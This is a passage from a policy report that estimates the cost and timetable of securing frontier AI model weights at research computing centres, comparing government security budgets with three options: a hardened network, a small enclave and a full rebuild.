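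A related Pentagon pilot, RAMP-C, paid Nvidia and other companies to make test chips on 18A, Intel's advanced manufacturing process. The pilot lasted about five years, from 2021 to July 2026 (James, *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*, 2026). Its customers can now move into Secure Enclave for trusted manufacturing in larger volumes, according to Smith's *Intel Foundry Wraps RAMP-C, Shifts Focus to Secure Enclave* (2026). After making a test chip, a company that wanted to produce an AI processor this way would still have to adapt its full design to Intel's process and order it in volume.

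The $3 billion is more than eleven times the capital cost of Isambard-AI. It would come to about $550,000 per GPU if a center that size had to cover it alone, or $3,000 per chip if spread over a million chips. Neither figure is the price of a secure AI processor, because the program serves military customers who need many kinds of chips and builds on factories that Intel was already paying for. But the total shows why a university can't buy secure manufacturing as an optional extra.

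Better checks inside ordinary factories might cost less than separate production. At a workshop summarized by NIST, an IBM researcher described using data collected during fabrication to detect malicious changes without destroying the chip. Only the factory has that data, so a center would need the manufacturer's cooperation. Another presentation concluded that cloud companies, which buy far more chips than any research center, have to verify that their hardware is authentic but "can't do it alone".

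### Keeping or replacing an installed machine

Whether a center can keep its machine depends partly on the main processor. Bristol's Isambard-AI uses the GH200, which joins a Hopper GPU to a Grace processor. The GPU has confidential computing features, but they need matching support from the main processor, which Grace lacks. No software update can fix that, so under the draft SL5 standard Bristol would have to replace all 5,448 GH200s before using the machine in a weight enclave. A center with H100s and suitable Intel or AMD processors could turn on confidential computing, but the links within its eight-GPU groups would still be unencrypted.

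The strongest argument for keeping such a machine is that Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that hosts o3, also uses the GH200. OpenAI and the US government accepted it, presumably because the classified network, guards and cleared staff made up for what the chips lacked. A university with comparable protection could reasonably do the same. RAND's inference-only design may also depend less on new chips, because fixed software and a nearly empty hall leave an attacker fewer ways to reach the GPU through the server.

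Strangers have run code on the installed machines for years, though, and technicians without special vetting have repaired them. Staff can reinstall the firmware and check its signatures, but they would have to open every server to look for added parts. Apart from shipping, these checks would cost about as much as inspecting new machines, and they couldn't recreate records of who had handled each part.

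Replacement is far more expensive than inspection. Suppose a machine the size of Isambard-AI cost $260 million, with 70% spent on GPUs and 15% on the processors, circuit boards and network built around them. Replacing those parts at the same prices would cost $221 million, while the building, plant and storage could stay. The added cost of security is lower, because the center would eventually have bought a new machine anyway. The table assumes that the old parts lose their value evenly over five years.

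| Age of the machine when replaced | Value lost if the center scraps it | Value lost if it recovers half by selling or reusing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $177 million | $88 million |
| 2 years | $133 million | $66 million |
| 3 years | $88 million | $44 million |
| 4 years | $44 million | $22 million |
| 5 years | None | None |

Even at three years, scrapping the machine would waste about 25 times the cost of careful buying. A center can avoid nearly all of this loss through timing. Bristol completed Isambard-AI in 2025, so a five-year life would end in 2030, when a conventional hall started in early 2027 would be ready. A center on that schedule could keep its old machine for open research until then and install the new one directly in the secure hall.

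A center that only wants to run a finished model may not need to replace the whole machine. The 1-megabit-per-second channel discussed earlier can carry about 31,000 tokens per second. Four Rubin racks hold 288 GPUs, so each GPU would need to produce only about 110 tokens per second to fill that channel. Current systems can probably do this easily when they serve many users at once. At an assumed $70,000 per GPU, including its share of the rack, the four racks would cost about $20 million, less than a tenth of the price of full replacement. Researchers who want to fine-tune large models would need more hardware.

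A small machine is also easier to inspect. X-raying and testing all 288 GPUs would cost about $750,000, roughly the same as testing the sample of 300 from the larger machine. Even if a spy had altered only one GPU, the inspectors would check it, although they might still miss a change inside the chip.

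## What centers spend on security now, and what public AI computing is promised

The US Department of Energy has $190 million a year for security at its science laboratories, about 2.3% of the budget of the office that runs them. Its nuclear weapons sites get more than six times as much for physical security alone. Governments have promised or spent billions on public AI computing, including the National AI Research Resource, the Genesis Mission, Isambard-AI and the European Union's AI factories. The public plans for these projects rely on ordinary government or commercial protections and don't specify any funding for resisting state-level attackers.

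### The science laboratories

The Department of Energy's Office of Science is responsible for ten national laboratories, including Oak Ridge and Argonne, and three other federal sites. The department's *Safeguards and Security FY 2027 Congressional Justification* breaks down their security budget. Congress hasn't yet passed a budget for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

| Security at the science laboratories | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
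|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | $82.5 million | $89.1 million |
| Guards | $57.4 million | $59.6 million |
| Fences, alarms and entry systems | $20.7 million | $21.0 million |
| Vetting of staff and visitors | $10.7 million | $11.1 million |
| Program management | $9.4 million | $11.8 million |
| Protection of classified and sensitive information | $5.8 million | $6.0 million |
| Control of nuclear material | $3.5 million | $3.9 million |
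| Total | $190.0 million | $202.5 million |

The Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* implies a total budget of $8.24 billion for the office in fiscal 2026 and gives the 2027 request as $7.14 billion. On those figures, security's share would rise from 2.3% to 2.8%, mostly because the total would shrink. But the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* puts the request for all programs under the department's Under Secretary for Science, of which the office is the largest, at $8.38 billion, slightly more than in 2026. Security's share of that wider total would be 2.4%.

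The budget pays for nearly 550 physical security staff and 170 cybersecurity staff, an average of 42 and 13 per site. Thirteen people could keep two analysts on duty around the clock, with three left for other cybersecurity work. A large laboratory such as Oak Ridge presumably has many more than a small one. Sharing a security operations center also helps, and the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security FY 2026 Congressional Justification* describes setting one up for the whole Office of Science.

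That document also says that cybersecurity requirements were growing while the budget stayed flat. The cybersecurity line was the same in fiscal 2025 and 2026, so if costs rose by 3%, the laboratories lost about $2.5 million in buying power. The $6.6 million increase requested for 2027 would make up that loss and leave a little over $4 million for new work, before accounting for another year of inflation.

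Labor makes up about 90% of the laboratories' physical security requirement, or about $186,000 for each of the 550 staff. The earlier estimate for a secure hall assumed $100,000 per guard, or $1.5 million a year for 15 guards. At the laboratories' average, those guards would cost $2.8 million a year. That average also covers managers and vetting specialists, so a guard probably costs between $100,000 and $186,000.

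Cybersecurity costs the laboratories about $485,000 per specialist. If each specialist cost $188,000, the figure used for the hall's technical staff, wages would account for only $32 million of the $82.5 million. The other $50 million, about $1.60 for every dollar of wages, would go to software, equipment and outside services. A center that budgeted only for analysts' salaries could badly underestimate the cost of monitoring.

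Some of this money pays for physical security, such as armed officers at an Oak Ridge building that holds nuclear material. But state-backed hackers are already a concern. The cybersecurity program watches for "advanced persistent threats", skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time. It lists AI and high-performance computing among the research they try to steal. The laboratories have to resist these intruders while admitting many guest researchers and outside users, who are part of a combined population of more than 94,000.

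### The weapons sites

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and factories, spends far more on security than the science laboratories do. *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists $1.245 billion for physical security in fiscal 2026 and $688 million for information technology and cybersecurity. NNSA wants to raise these to $1.306 billion and $935 million. The $247 million increase requested for information technology and cybersecurity is about three times the science laboratories' entire cybersecurity budget.

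NNSA may not get the full amount, because the House committee's bill would give the agency 17% less than it requested overall. The technology line also includes ordinary office computing, so it overstates spending on security.

The weapons sites employ about 60,000 people, mostly at eight locations, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Physical security therefore costs about $21,000 per worker. At the science laboratories, security other than cybersecurity costs about $1,100 per person, but the 94,000 people counted there include guests who may visit for only a few days. Even if half of them were brief visitors and were left out, the weapons sites would still spend nine times as much per person.

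Costs at the weapons sites don't transfer directly to a university. Those sites have to stop armed attackers from seizing plutonium or a warhead, while someone stealing weights would more likely try to copy them unnoticed. The rate per worker also understates the cost for a small site. At $21,000 per worker, the secure hall discussed earlier, with 43 people including 15 guards, would have a physical security budget of $0.9 million, which wouldn't pay for the guards. Guard staffing depends on the number of doors and the hours they must be covered, and a site with few workers needs guards overnight just as a large one does.

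The size of the NNSA budget helps explain why OpenAI's o3 could go to Los Alamos. The government was already paying for the fences, guards and classified network there, so protecting o3's weights as well probably added little cost.

### Universities

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds many of the large computers at American universities, but its budget is less informative about security. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes the Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program, which funds security research rather than guards or monitoring at computing centers. Centers generally pay for protection from the same awards that fund their machines' operation, so it competes with user support, repairs and electricity.

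JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed cybersecurity at NSF's major facilities in 2021. It recommended against detailed rules for all of them, because a telescope, a research ship and a computing center face different risks. The advice is sensible for open science, but it leaves each facility to decide how much to spend on security, with no standard percentage to cite when asking NSF for more money.

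Isambard-AI costs about $22 million to $26 million a year to run. If a center of that size spent the same percentages on security as the Energy Department's science laboratories, it would have roughly $510,000 to $600,000 a year for all security, including $220,000 to $260,000 for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity budget would pay for about one analyst during office hours with a specialist on call. The entire security budget would not cover keeping one in-house analyst on duty around the clock, which costs about $760,000 at the Pentagon's rates.

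Some centers will spend more, especially those that hold medical records or defense data. Others can rely on the university's police and central security team, whose costs don't appear in the center's accounts. In either case, spending is unlikely to come close to the $6.8 million payroll estimated for the secure hall.

### AI companies

Frontier AI companies rarely publish their security budgets. The best-known figure comes from the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, in which the company expected 5% to 10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy, so the figure is better treated as a 2024 planning estimate than as a current commitment or a count of staff.

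Anthropic's estimate was also for a lower level of protection than the one considered here. It covered the company's ASL-3 security standard, which is aimed mainly at non-state attackers. Assessments that Anthropic disputes place that standard at or just below SL3. Resisting states would presumably take a larger share of staff or a much narrower set of things to protect.

A small research computing center could match the AI industry's share of security staff, 5% to 10%, and still be unable to monitor its network overnight. At a center with 20 technical staff, that share is one or two people, and filling a single post around the clock takes five. At a hypothetical company with 3,000 employees, the same share is 150 to 300 people, more than the security team of about 100 in RAND's SL4 benchmark.

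### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is an American plan to give academics access to computers, data and AI models that only large companies can otherwise afford. In 2023 a government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, an average of $433 million a year. Of the total, $2.25 billion was for the organizations that would provide the computers and other resources.

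NSF opened a pilot version in January 2024, using existing programs and contributions from other agencies and companies. It has since launched much less than the task force planned. In September 2026 it created an operations center to expand access to computing. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) describes the center as part of a wider effort. The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run it together (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*).

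A month earlier, NSF had announced a $100 million program for regional AI computing hubs. Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* that the program will start with ten hubs and encourage them to connect with the national centers. An equal split would give each hub $10 million. A hub that tried to hold frontier weights would spend two-thirds of its grant on one year of the secure hall's payroll, before buying any computers.

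The NAIRR pilot includes NAIRR Secure, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, which lets approved researchers study private data such as medical records without exposing it. Protecting a frontier model requires some of the same controls, such as access logs and isolated workspaces. But rules for medical data are designed mainly to stop criminals, careless staff and nosy insiders, and they don't require a building that can resist a foreign intelligence service.

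The program's aims also make a high level of security harder to achieve. NSF says the regional hubs will expand access for researchers, students and educators through partnerships with state and local governments. A hub with those users could host open models for everyone and send questions to a protected model elsewhere, but it would be a poor place to keep the protected model's weights.

### The Genesis Mission

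President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by connecting supercomputers, laboratory instruments, data and AI models. It is the American program most likely to put frontier models inside national laboratories.

Its funding includes several overlapping sums. The largest is the $1.2 billion that the administration requested for fiscal 2027 for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which received nothing in fiscal 2026. The U.S. Government budget links this money to seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, an average of about $170 million each. The money would come from funds that Congress had already approved for hydrogen projects, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

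*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that both chambers of Congress have rejected the administration's request. A Senate draft instead allows about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three existing offices, or 39% of the amount requested. The laboratories are operating at last year's funding levels under a stopgap measure that expires on December 11, 2026.

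In a 2025 law, Congress provided $150 million for civilian work on AI for science and $115 million for NNSA, but most of the funding has come from the Department of Energy's regular budgets, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. In October 2026 the department announced $159 million for larger research projects (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Those awards brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

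Wilkinson also reports commitments of more than $5 billion from about 15 other federal agencies and $2.5 billion from companies. Adding these to the appropriations would be misleading, because the companies are contributing computing time, access to models and tokens, and other support, and the agencies may be counting work they would have done anyway. Token access also gives the laboratories less reason to host model weights, because researchers can query a model that stays on the company's servers.

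The request includes some money for security, but the amount is unclear. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* mentions supercomputers, equipment and infrastructure but gives no separate sum for protecting them. The science laboratories' security request includes "initial support" for Genesis cybersecurity and for vetting people who want to use its new cloud platform. The $6.6 million increase for cybersecurity must also pay for a federal monitoring requirement. Even if all of it went to Genesis, it would equal 0.55% of the $1.2 billion.

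The executive order requires the Genesis platform to follow the applicable federal rules on cybersecurity, supply chains and classified information. These rules could be strict for a classified project at Los Alamos and fairly ordinary for an open one at Argonne. They don't set a security level for model weights comparable to SL4 or SL5.

Congress may be willing to consider the question. The House committee supports the Genesis Mission but has asked for more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). A secure hall would fit into such an account, but it would have to compete with research for funding, which is already a sensitive subject. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

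The department's figures give some support to both sides of that dispute. The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows requested AI spending outside the new office falling from $889 million to $769 million, though the Office of Science's share hardly changes. The Office of Science's total budget would fall by $1.1 billion under the request. With less money for research, scientists might well see a multimillion-dollar guard force as a cut to their own work.

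### Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI is the simplest case because it already exists. It costs over £300 million in total, including five to six years of running costs, which averages $65 million to $78 million a year at $1.30 to the pound. The British government has also promised about £1 billion to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, or roughly $260 million a year if spent evenly over five years.

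The published price does not list security separately, although it must cover some, such as the firewall and the monitoring contract. The required security level is only Official. Government guidance has described the attackers for this level as people with limited capabilities and resources, such as activists, competent individual hackers and most criminal groups. That corresponds roughly to SL2 to SL3 on RAND's scale.

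Bristol's designers considered state-sponsored hackers, so the machine may be better protected than its tier requires. But the funder asked and paid for the Official tier. Protecting the machine against state-level attackers would be a new project with its own budget, and the most expensive parts, such as the processors and the building, are already in place.

### The European Union's factories and gigafactories

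The European Union funds its public AI computers through EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU, national governments and private members. By late 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", which each combine a supercomputer with staff who help startups, companies and researchers use it. The EU and national governments planned to spend about €10 billion on these factories and the related supercomputers between 2021 and 2027. At an assumed $1.15 to the euro, that is about $1.6 billion a year.

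The planned gigafactories are much larger. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund, to be raised from public and private sources, for up to five of them. Each would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, 18 times as many as Isambard-AI. In January 2026 the EU's governments approved a change to EuroHPC's rules to let it support such sites.

The Commission presents the program partly as a way to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign AI infrastructure. European ownership would make it harder for a foreign court or company to cut off access, but it wouldn't do much against a spy among the staff or a flaw in an imported chip. The fund's announcement did not include a security budget or a security level comparable to SL4.

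Even so, a gigafactory could afford state-level protection more easily than any university. An equal split of the fund would give each site €4 billion, or $4.6 billion. The $8.2 million estimated earlier for securing a 5,000-square-foot room would be 0.2% of that. A site with 100,000 chips would need a much larger secure area if all of them handled frontier weights, but it could instead secure one small hall and leave the rest of the site open to commercial customers.

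### The budgets side by side

The table converts each sum to millions of dollars per year, assuming that the money for the regional hubs, the gigafactories and the British expansion is spread over five years. "Appropriated" includes money that the EU and its governments have budgeted, some of which they have already spent.

| Budget | Proposed | Appropriated | Spent or being spent | Security requirement |
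|---|---|---|---|---|
| US science laboratories, all security | 202.5 | 190 | – | Federal and department rules |
| – of which cybersecurity | 89.1 | 82.5 | – | Same |
| US weapons sites, physical security | 1,306 | 1,245 | – | Rules for nuclear and classified material |
| US weapons sites, technology and cybersecurity | 935 | 688 | – | Same |
| NAIRR, 2023 task force plan | 433 | – | – | Secure part for private data |
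| NSF regional hubs | 20 | – | – | No SL level named |
| Genesis Mission | 1,200 (request); 468 (Senate draft) | 265, once | – | Federal rules, no SL level |
| Isambard-AI | – | – | 65–78 | UK Official |
| British expansion | 260 | – | – | No SL level named |
| EU AI factories and supercomputers | – | 1,600 | – | No SL level named |
| EU gigafactories | 4,600 | – | – | No SL level named |

Some rows overlap. For example, guards paid for by the science laboratories' budget would also protect a Genesis supercomputer at Oak Ridge, and some of the $265 million went to NNSA. Most of the proposed money may also never be provided.

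How a program divides its security money matters as much as the total. If Congress passed the Senate's figure for Genesis and the department reserved the science laboratories' usual 2.3% for security, that would provide about $10.8 million a year. This would cover the $6.8 million payroll of one secure hall. Split equally among the ten science laboratories, it would be about $1.1 million each, enough to keep one analyst on duty at all hours and little else.

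The regional hubs have the same problem on a smaller scale. At 2.3%, each hub would have $230,000 for security over the life of its grant. Even if ten hubs pooled their shares, the $2.3 million would cover only four months of the secure hall's payroll. A funder that wants academics to work with protected weights would do better to pay for one secure site and give the other centers access to it.

Such a site would also need to be funded differently from most of these programs. Legislatures and foundations are often willing to pay for a new computer, which is a single large purchase, but guards, cleared operators and analysts must be paid for as long as the weights are on site. A center that funded its security program with a five-year grant would need new funding in the sixth year or have to send the weights back.

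## A worked budget and timetable for one center

Hardening a 5-megawatt center's existing network to the Pentagon's CMMC Level 3 would cost $6 million to $43 million over five years. This is the cheapest of the three options, but it wouldn't stop a state-level attacker. Over the same period, a small accredited enclave that only runs finished models would cost $38 million to $126 million, and rebuilding the whole center toward SL5 would cost $110 million to $337 million. A rebuilt center that needed government accreditation would probably not open before 2031.

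### The inputs

The example is an American center with a machine like Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* puts the facility's price at £225 million, or about $290 million at $1.30 to the pound. TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know* puts its running costs at roughly £75 million over five years, or $19.5 million a year. The Pentagon's estimates for small organizations come from the CMMC rule in the Federal Register (2024).

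In the table, "measured" means a recorded average or a price somebody paid, and "official" means a government estimate or budget. "Assumed" covers everything else, including figures taken from other kinds of projects.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Machine and buildings | $290 million | Measured (University of Bristol) |
| Running cost | $19.5 million a year | Assumed, from TechFinitive |
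| Level 3, small organization | $2.7 million, then $0.49 million a year | Official (Federal Register) |
| Level 3, larger organization | $21.1 million, then $4.12 million a year | Official (Pentagon, via Potomac Officers Club and Greenberg Traurig) |
| Level 2 work and certificate | $0.5–1.2 million | Hours assumed; rates and certificate official (Pentagon) |
| Security for a secure room | $1,440 per square foot; $1,305 above 5,000 square feet | Multiples official (Army Corps of Engineers); office price of $450 assumed |
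| Design and contingencies | Multiply by 1.145 | Official (Pentagon) |
| Ordinary 5-megawatt hall | $49 million | Official (Jefferson Lab project) |
| Extra power and cooling | $8–9 million per megawatt | Assumed, from Turner & Townsend's index |
| Cleared technical employee | $188,000 a year | Pay measured (ClearanceJobs survey); benefits assumed |
| Guard | $100,000–186,000 a year | Low figure assumed; high figure from official budget (Department of Energy) |
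| Pay during a clearance wait | $125,000 per person | Waiting time measured (ClearanceJobs); pay as above |
| GPUs for the enclave | $70,000 each, 0.2 megawatts per 72 | Assumed |
| Hardware checks | $0.55–3.5 million, then 20% a year | Hours and yearly share assumed; rates official (Pentagon) |
| Monitoring tools | $0.50–1.60 per dollar of analysts' wages | Low figure assumed; high figure inferred from official budget (Department of Energy) |
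| Red-team exercise | $0.62 million for 12 weeks | Team assumed; rates official (Pentagon) |
| Electricity and upkeep | $100 per megawatt-hour; 2% of secure works a year | Assumed |

Two of Bristol's figures provide a check on earlier assumptions. *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, another page from the university, values the 5,448 processors at about £25,000 each, or $177 million in total. This is close to the $182 million assumed for the GPUs in the earlier estimate of replacement costs. The same page describes a data hall about 12 meters square, or 1,550 square feet, so the 5,000-square-foot secure room in the earlier examples would also have space for researchers' terminals and analysts' desks.

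A center with offices and plant inside its boundary would need more space. A 5-megawatt center would need 16,000 to 24,000 square feet at the ratio of floor area to power in ORNL's planned classified building. The rebuild below uses 5,000 square feet as its low case and Jefferson Lab's 30,000 as its high case.

### Hardening the existing network

This option needs no new building, processors or guards. The Pentagon doesn't divide its Level 3 costs by type, so this budget lists nearly everything under continuous monitoring. At the small organization's rate, set-up costs $2.7 million plus $0.5 million for the Level 2 work, or $3.2 million in total. At the larger organization's rate, it costs $21.1 million plus $1.2 million for the Level 2 work, or $22.3 million in total.

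The yearly cost is $0.5 million to $4.1 million. About $0.1 million of that is the annual penetration test, which should be counted under red-teaming. A Level 3 organization must also renew its Level 2 certificate every three years, which adds about $35,000 a year. The midpoint used earlier, $8 million to $9 million for set-up and $1.4 million a year, is probably the best single guess.

### Adding a small enclave

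In the low case, the center converts a room, installs one rack of 72 GPUs, and locks the room at night. In the high case, it builds a new structure with four racks and keeps operators on duty at all hours. Both cases have three guards on duty around the clock. The center's open machine stays where it is.

| Expense | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Building, once | 2,000 sq ft × $1,440 × 1.145, plus 0.2 MW × $8 million = $4.9 million | 5,000 sq ft × $1,890 × 1.145, plus 0.8 MW × $9 million = $18.0 million |
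| Staff, once | Recruits wait in their old jobs = $0 | 33 people × $125,000 = $4.1 million |
| Hardware, once | 72 GPUs × $70,000, plus $0.55 million of checks = $5.6 million | 288 GPUs × $70,000, plus $1.1 million of checks and $5 million of design = $26.3 million |
| Monitoring and network, once | $2.7 million + $0.5 million = $3.2 million | $7.5 million + $1.2 million = $8.7 million |
| Total, once | $13.7 million | $57.1 million |
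| Building, yearly | Power and upkeep = $0.2 million | $0.9 million |
| Staff, yearly | 8 × $188,000, plus 15 guards × $100,000 = $3.0 million | 23 × $188,000, plus 15 guards × $186,000 = $7.1 million |
| Hardware, yearly | $0.1 million | $0.2 million |
| Monitoring, yearly | 5 analysts × $188,000 × 1.5 = $1.4 million | 10 analysts × $188,000 × 2.6 = $4.9 million |
| Red-teaming, yearly | One exercise every three years = $0.2 million | One exercise a year = $0.6 million |
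| Total, yearly | $4.9 million | $13.7 million |

The $1,890 in the high case includes the $450 office price as well as the security cost, because a new structure has to include the room. The table counts analysts only under monitoring, and their wages and tools replace the yearly Level 3 cost. Yearly costs make up 64% of the five-year total in the low case and 55% in the high case, so a construction grant would cover less than half of the total in either case.

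The $5 million for design is a tenth of the $50 million assumed earlier for RAND's inference-only design. If one center had to pay the full $50 million, the high five-year total would rise from $126 million to $171 million. The low case includes no design work, so the resulting center would be closer to SL4 than to SL5.

### Rebuilding the whole center

A rebuild puts a new 5-megawatt machine in a new secure hall. The table leaves out about $221 million for the new processors and boards, on the assumption that the center would have replaced its machine anyway. The high case assumes that the old machine is only three years old when the new one arrives, and that the center recovers half of the old machine's remaining value.

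| Expense | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Building, once | $49 million, plus 5,000 sq ft × $1,440 × 1.145 = $57.2 million | $49 million, plus 30,000 sq ft × $1,305 × 1.145 = $93.8 million |
| Staff, once | $0 | 100 people × $125,000 = $12.5 million |
| Hardware, once | Checks = $3.5 million | Checks, plus $44.2 million of lost value = $47.7 million |
| Monitoring and network, once | $3.2 million | $22.3 million |
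| Total, once | $63.9 million | $176.3 million |
| Building, yearly | Upkeep = $0.2 million | $0.9 million |
| Staff, yearly | 17 × $188,000, 15 guards × $100,000, raises for 6 engineers = $5.0 million | 85 × $188,000, 15 guards × $186,000, raises for 6 engineers = $19.1 million |
| Hardware, yearly | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |
| Monitoring, yearly | 10 analysts × $188,000 × 1.5 = $2.8 million | 15 analysts × $188,000 × 2.6 = $7.3 million |
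| Red-teaming, yearly | One exercise a year = $0.6 million | Four government-style exercises = $4.2 million |
| Total, yearly | $9.3 million | $32.2 million |

The high case uses RAND's benchmark of about 100 security staff, including the 15 analysts. It counts only a $53,000 raise for each of the six existing engineers.

A funder's bill would be much larger than this because it would include the full price of the new machine, whether or not that counts as security spending. The one-off cost would then be about $285 million to $353 million.

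Even the high case might not reach SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that this level needs counterintelligence support and forms of physical isolation that private organizations can't arrange alone. A university would have the same difficulty. The table includes no price for the government's help and no separate price for the 100-decibel shielding in the draft SL5 standard. If shielding the high case's 30,000 square feet cost three times as much as the Corps's multiple allows, the total would rise by $31 million.

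### What moves the total most

The size of the security team and the treatment of the old machine matter most for the rebuild. The table starts from the high case and shows five-year totals.

| Security team | Old machine at the end of its life | Three years old, half its value recovered | Three years old, scrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people | $240 million | $284 million | $328 million |
| 100 people | $293 million | $337 million | $382 million |

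The next factor is the size of the protected area. Securing only a 10,000-square-foot data hall instead of the whole 30,000-square-foot building would save about $30 million. For the enclave, installing one rack of GPUs instead of four would cut the high total by about $24 million, including the savings on power and cooling. Locking the room at night would save only $7 million to $8 million.

The price of the original machine is also uncertain. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts a one-gigawatt AI data center at nearly $40 billion, or nearly $200 million for 5 megawatts. Isambard-AI cost almost 50% more than that, perhaps because small sites pay more per megawatt. A center that could buy at the lower price would still pay about the same for security.

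### The timetable

The dates below are based on an assumed start in January 2027. The durations for the enclave's design, construction and deliveries are also assumptions, while most other durations come from cases described earlier.

| Track | Hardened network | Enclave | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and design | – | 6–12 months | 18 months |
| Construction | – | 6–12 months | 18–30 months |
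| Certification or accreditation | 20–26 months, including the work | 12–18 months | 12–18 months |
| Clearances, in parallel | – | 8–12 months | 8–12 months |
| Hardware, in parallel | Included in the work | 6–12 months | Months for current chips; about 4 years for new security features |
| Ready | September 2028 to March 2029 | January 2029 to July 2030 | January 2031 to July 2032 |

The security work determines when the hardened network is finished, unless the Pentagon's pause leaves no government assessor available. Accreditation determines when the enclave is finished. It has to follow design and construction, and in the fast case it takes as long as both together. The rebuild's finish date depends on design, construction and accreditation, done in that order, and construction takes the longest in the slow case.

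If the center's own security chief accredited the site in three months, as the draft SL5 standard allows, the enclave could open between April 2028 and April 2029. The rebuilt hall could be ready between April 2030 and April 2031, but a center that wanted new security features in its chips would have to wait until early 2031 for them. A center that accepted chips already on sale could open earlier. Thiergart and colleagues warn that buyers can't gain influence over a chip company's plans retroactively.

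The design track could easily run longer than the table shows. The government sets no deadline for sponsoring a room, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory allowed five months just between inviting construction bids and awarding the contract. Electrical supply is harder to predict. Enlit reports that the local network operator installed Isambard-AI's 5-megawatt connection in three weeks, while *Sovereign by necessity?* describes lead times of years for the power and cooling of large AI sites. The three weeks probably exclude planning and substation equipment.

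The center shouldn't take delivery of its machine long before accreditation. Over an 18-month wait, four racks would lose $6 million in value, and a full $221 million set of processors and boards would lose $66 million. Running open research on them in the meantime would avoid the loss, but the center would then be running unvetted users' code on hardware it had just paid to inspect.

Some work can start before anyone has settled the funding. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post about preparing for an air gap, recommends projects that take time but don't yet slow anyone down. Its examples include laying spare network cables without using them and recording, with employees' consent, which websites they rely on. A research center could also do the following:

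- map how data leaves its systems
- begin the Level 2 work, which is useful for any of the three options
- ask which staff are eligible for a clearance and would accept a closed workplace
- look for a sponsoring agency and a suitable site
- require confidential computing in the tender for its next machine

Two in-house specialists could do much of this in a year for about $360,000. Clearance applications and the construction contract for an accredited room have to wait until the center has a sponsor.

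### Compared with existing budgets

The table compares one-off costs with the machine's purchase price, and yearly costs with the center's running and security costs. For the public programs, it uses each option's five-year total divided by five.

| Compared with | Hardened network | Enclave | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, $290 million | 1–8% | 5–20% | 22–61% |
| Running cost, $19.5 million a year | 3–21% | 25–70% | 48–165% |
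| Present security spending, about $0.5 million a year | 1–8 times | 10–27 times | 19–64 times |
| NAIRR task force plan, $433 million a year | 0.3–2% | 2–6% | 5–16% |
| Genesis Mission, Senate draft, $468 million a year | 0.2–2% | 2–5% | 5–14% |
| British computing expansion, $260 million a year | 0.4–3% | 3–10% | 8–26% |
| EU AI factories and supercomputers, $1.6 billion a year | 0.1–0.5% | 0.5–2% | 1–4% |
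| One NSF regional hub, $2 million a year | 0.6–4 times | 4–13 times | 11–34 times |

The figure for present security spending is the earlier estimate based on the Department of Energy's science laboratories.

A national program can afford an enclave, but an ordinary center can't. The purchase price would be modest compared with the machine's, but the yearly cost could equal most of the center's current operating budget. Britain's Sovereign AI program has £500 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. One enclave would use 6% to 19% of that over five years, and a rebuild 17% to 52%. However, that money is for supporting AI companies, and the program hasn't set any of it aside for an enclave.

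### Lost computing time

The budgets above leave out the cost of idle computers, which is about $4.8 million a month for this machine. A six-month closure would therefore waste about $29 million, equal to half the one-off cost of the enclave's high case.

The loss could be much larger at market prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that renting a current Nvidia rack on demand for a year costs more than buying it and running it for that year. At that rate, a month of a new $290 million machine would be worth more than $24 million. Isambard-AI's older processors would rent for less, and a university rarely sells its time, so $4.8 million is the safer figure for planning. The higher figure is closer to what users would pay to replace the lost time commercially.

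Delay matters to commercial operators for the same reason. In the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) financial model of data centers, the time needed to bring a site online affects returns more than energy costs or tax incentives do.

After the center opens, security also uses up computing time, both through the performance lost to confidential computing and through investigations, which are harder to budget for. The Foundation for American Innovation says the cost of stopping an AI data center complicates decisions about containing an intrusion. A center director might hesitate to shut down the machine over one suspicious login when downtime costs $1.1 million a week. The foundation also warns that ordinary monitoring methods may not work at the data rates of AI systems, so the monitoring budget could buy less protection than expected.

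### Slower research

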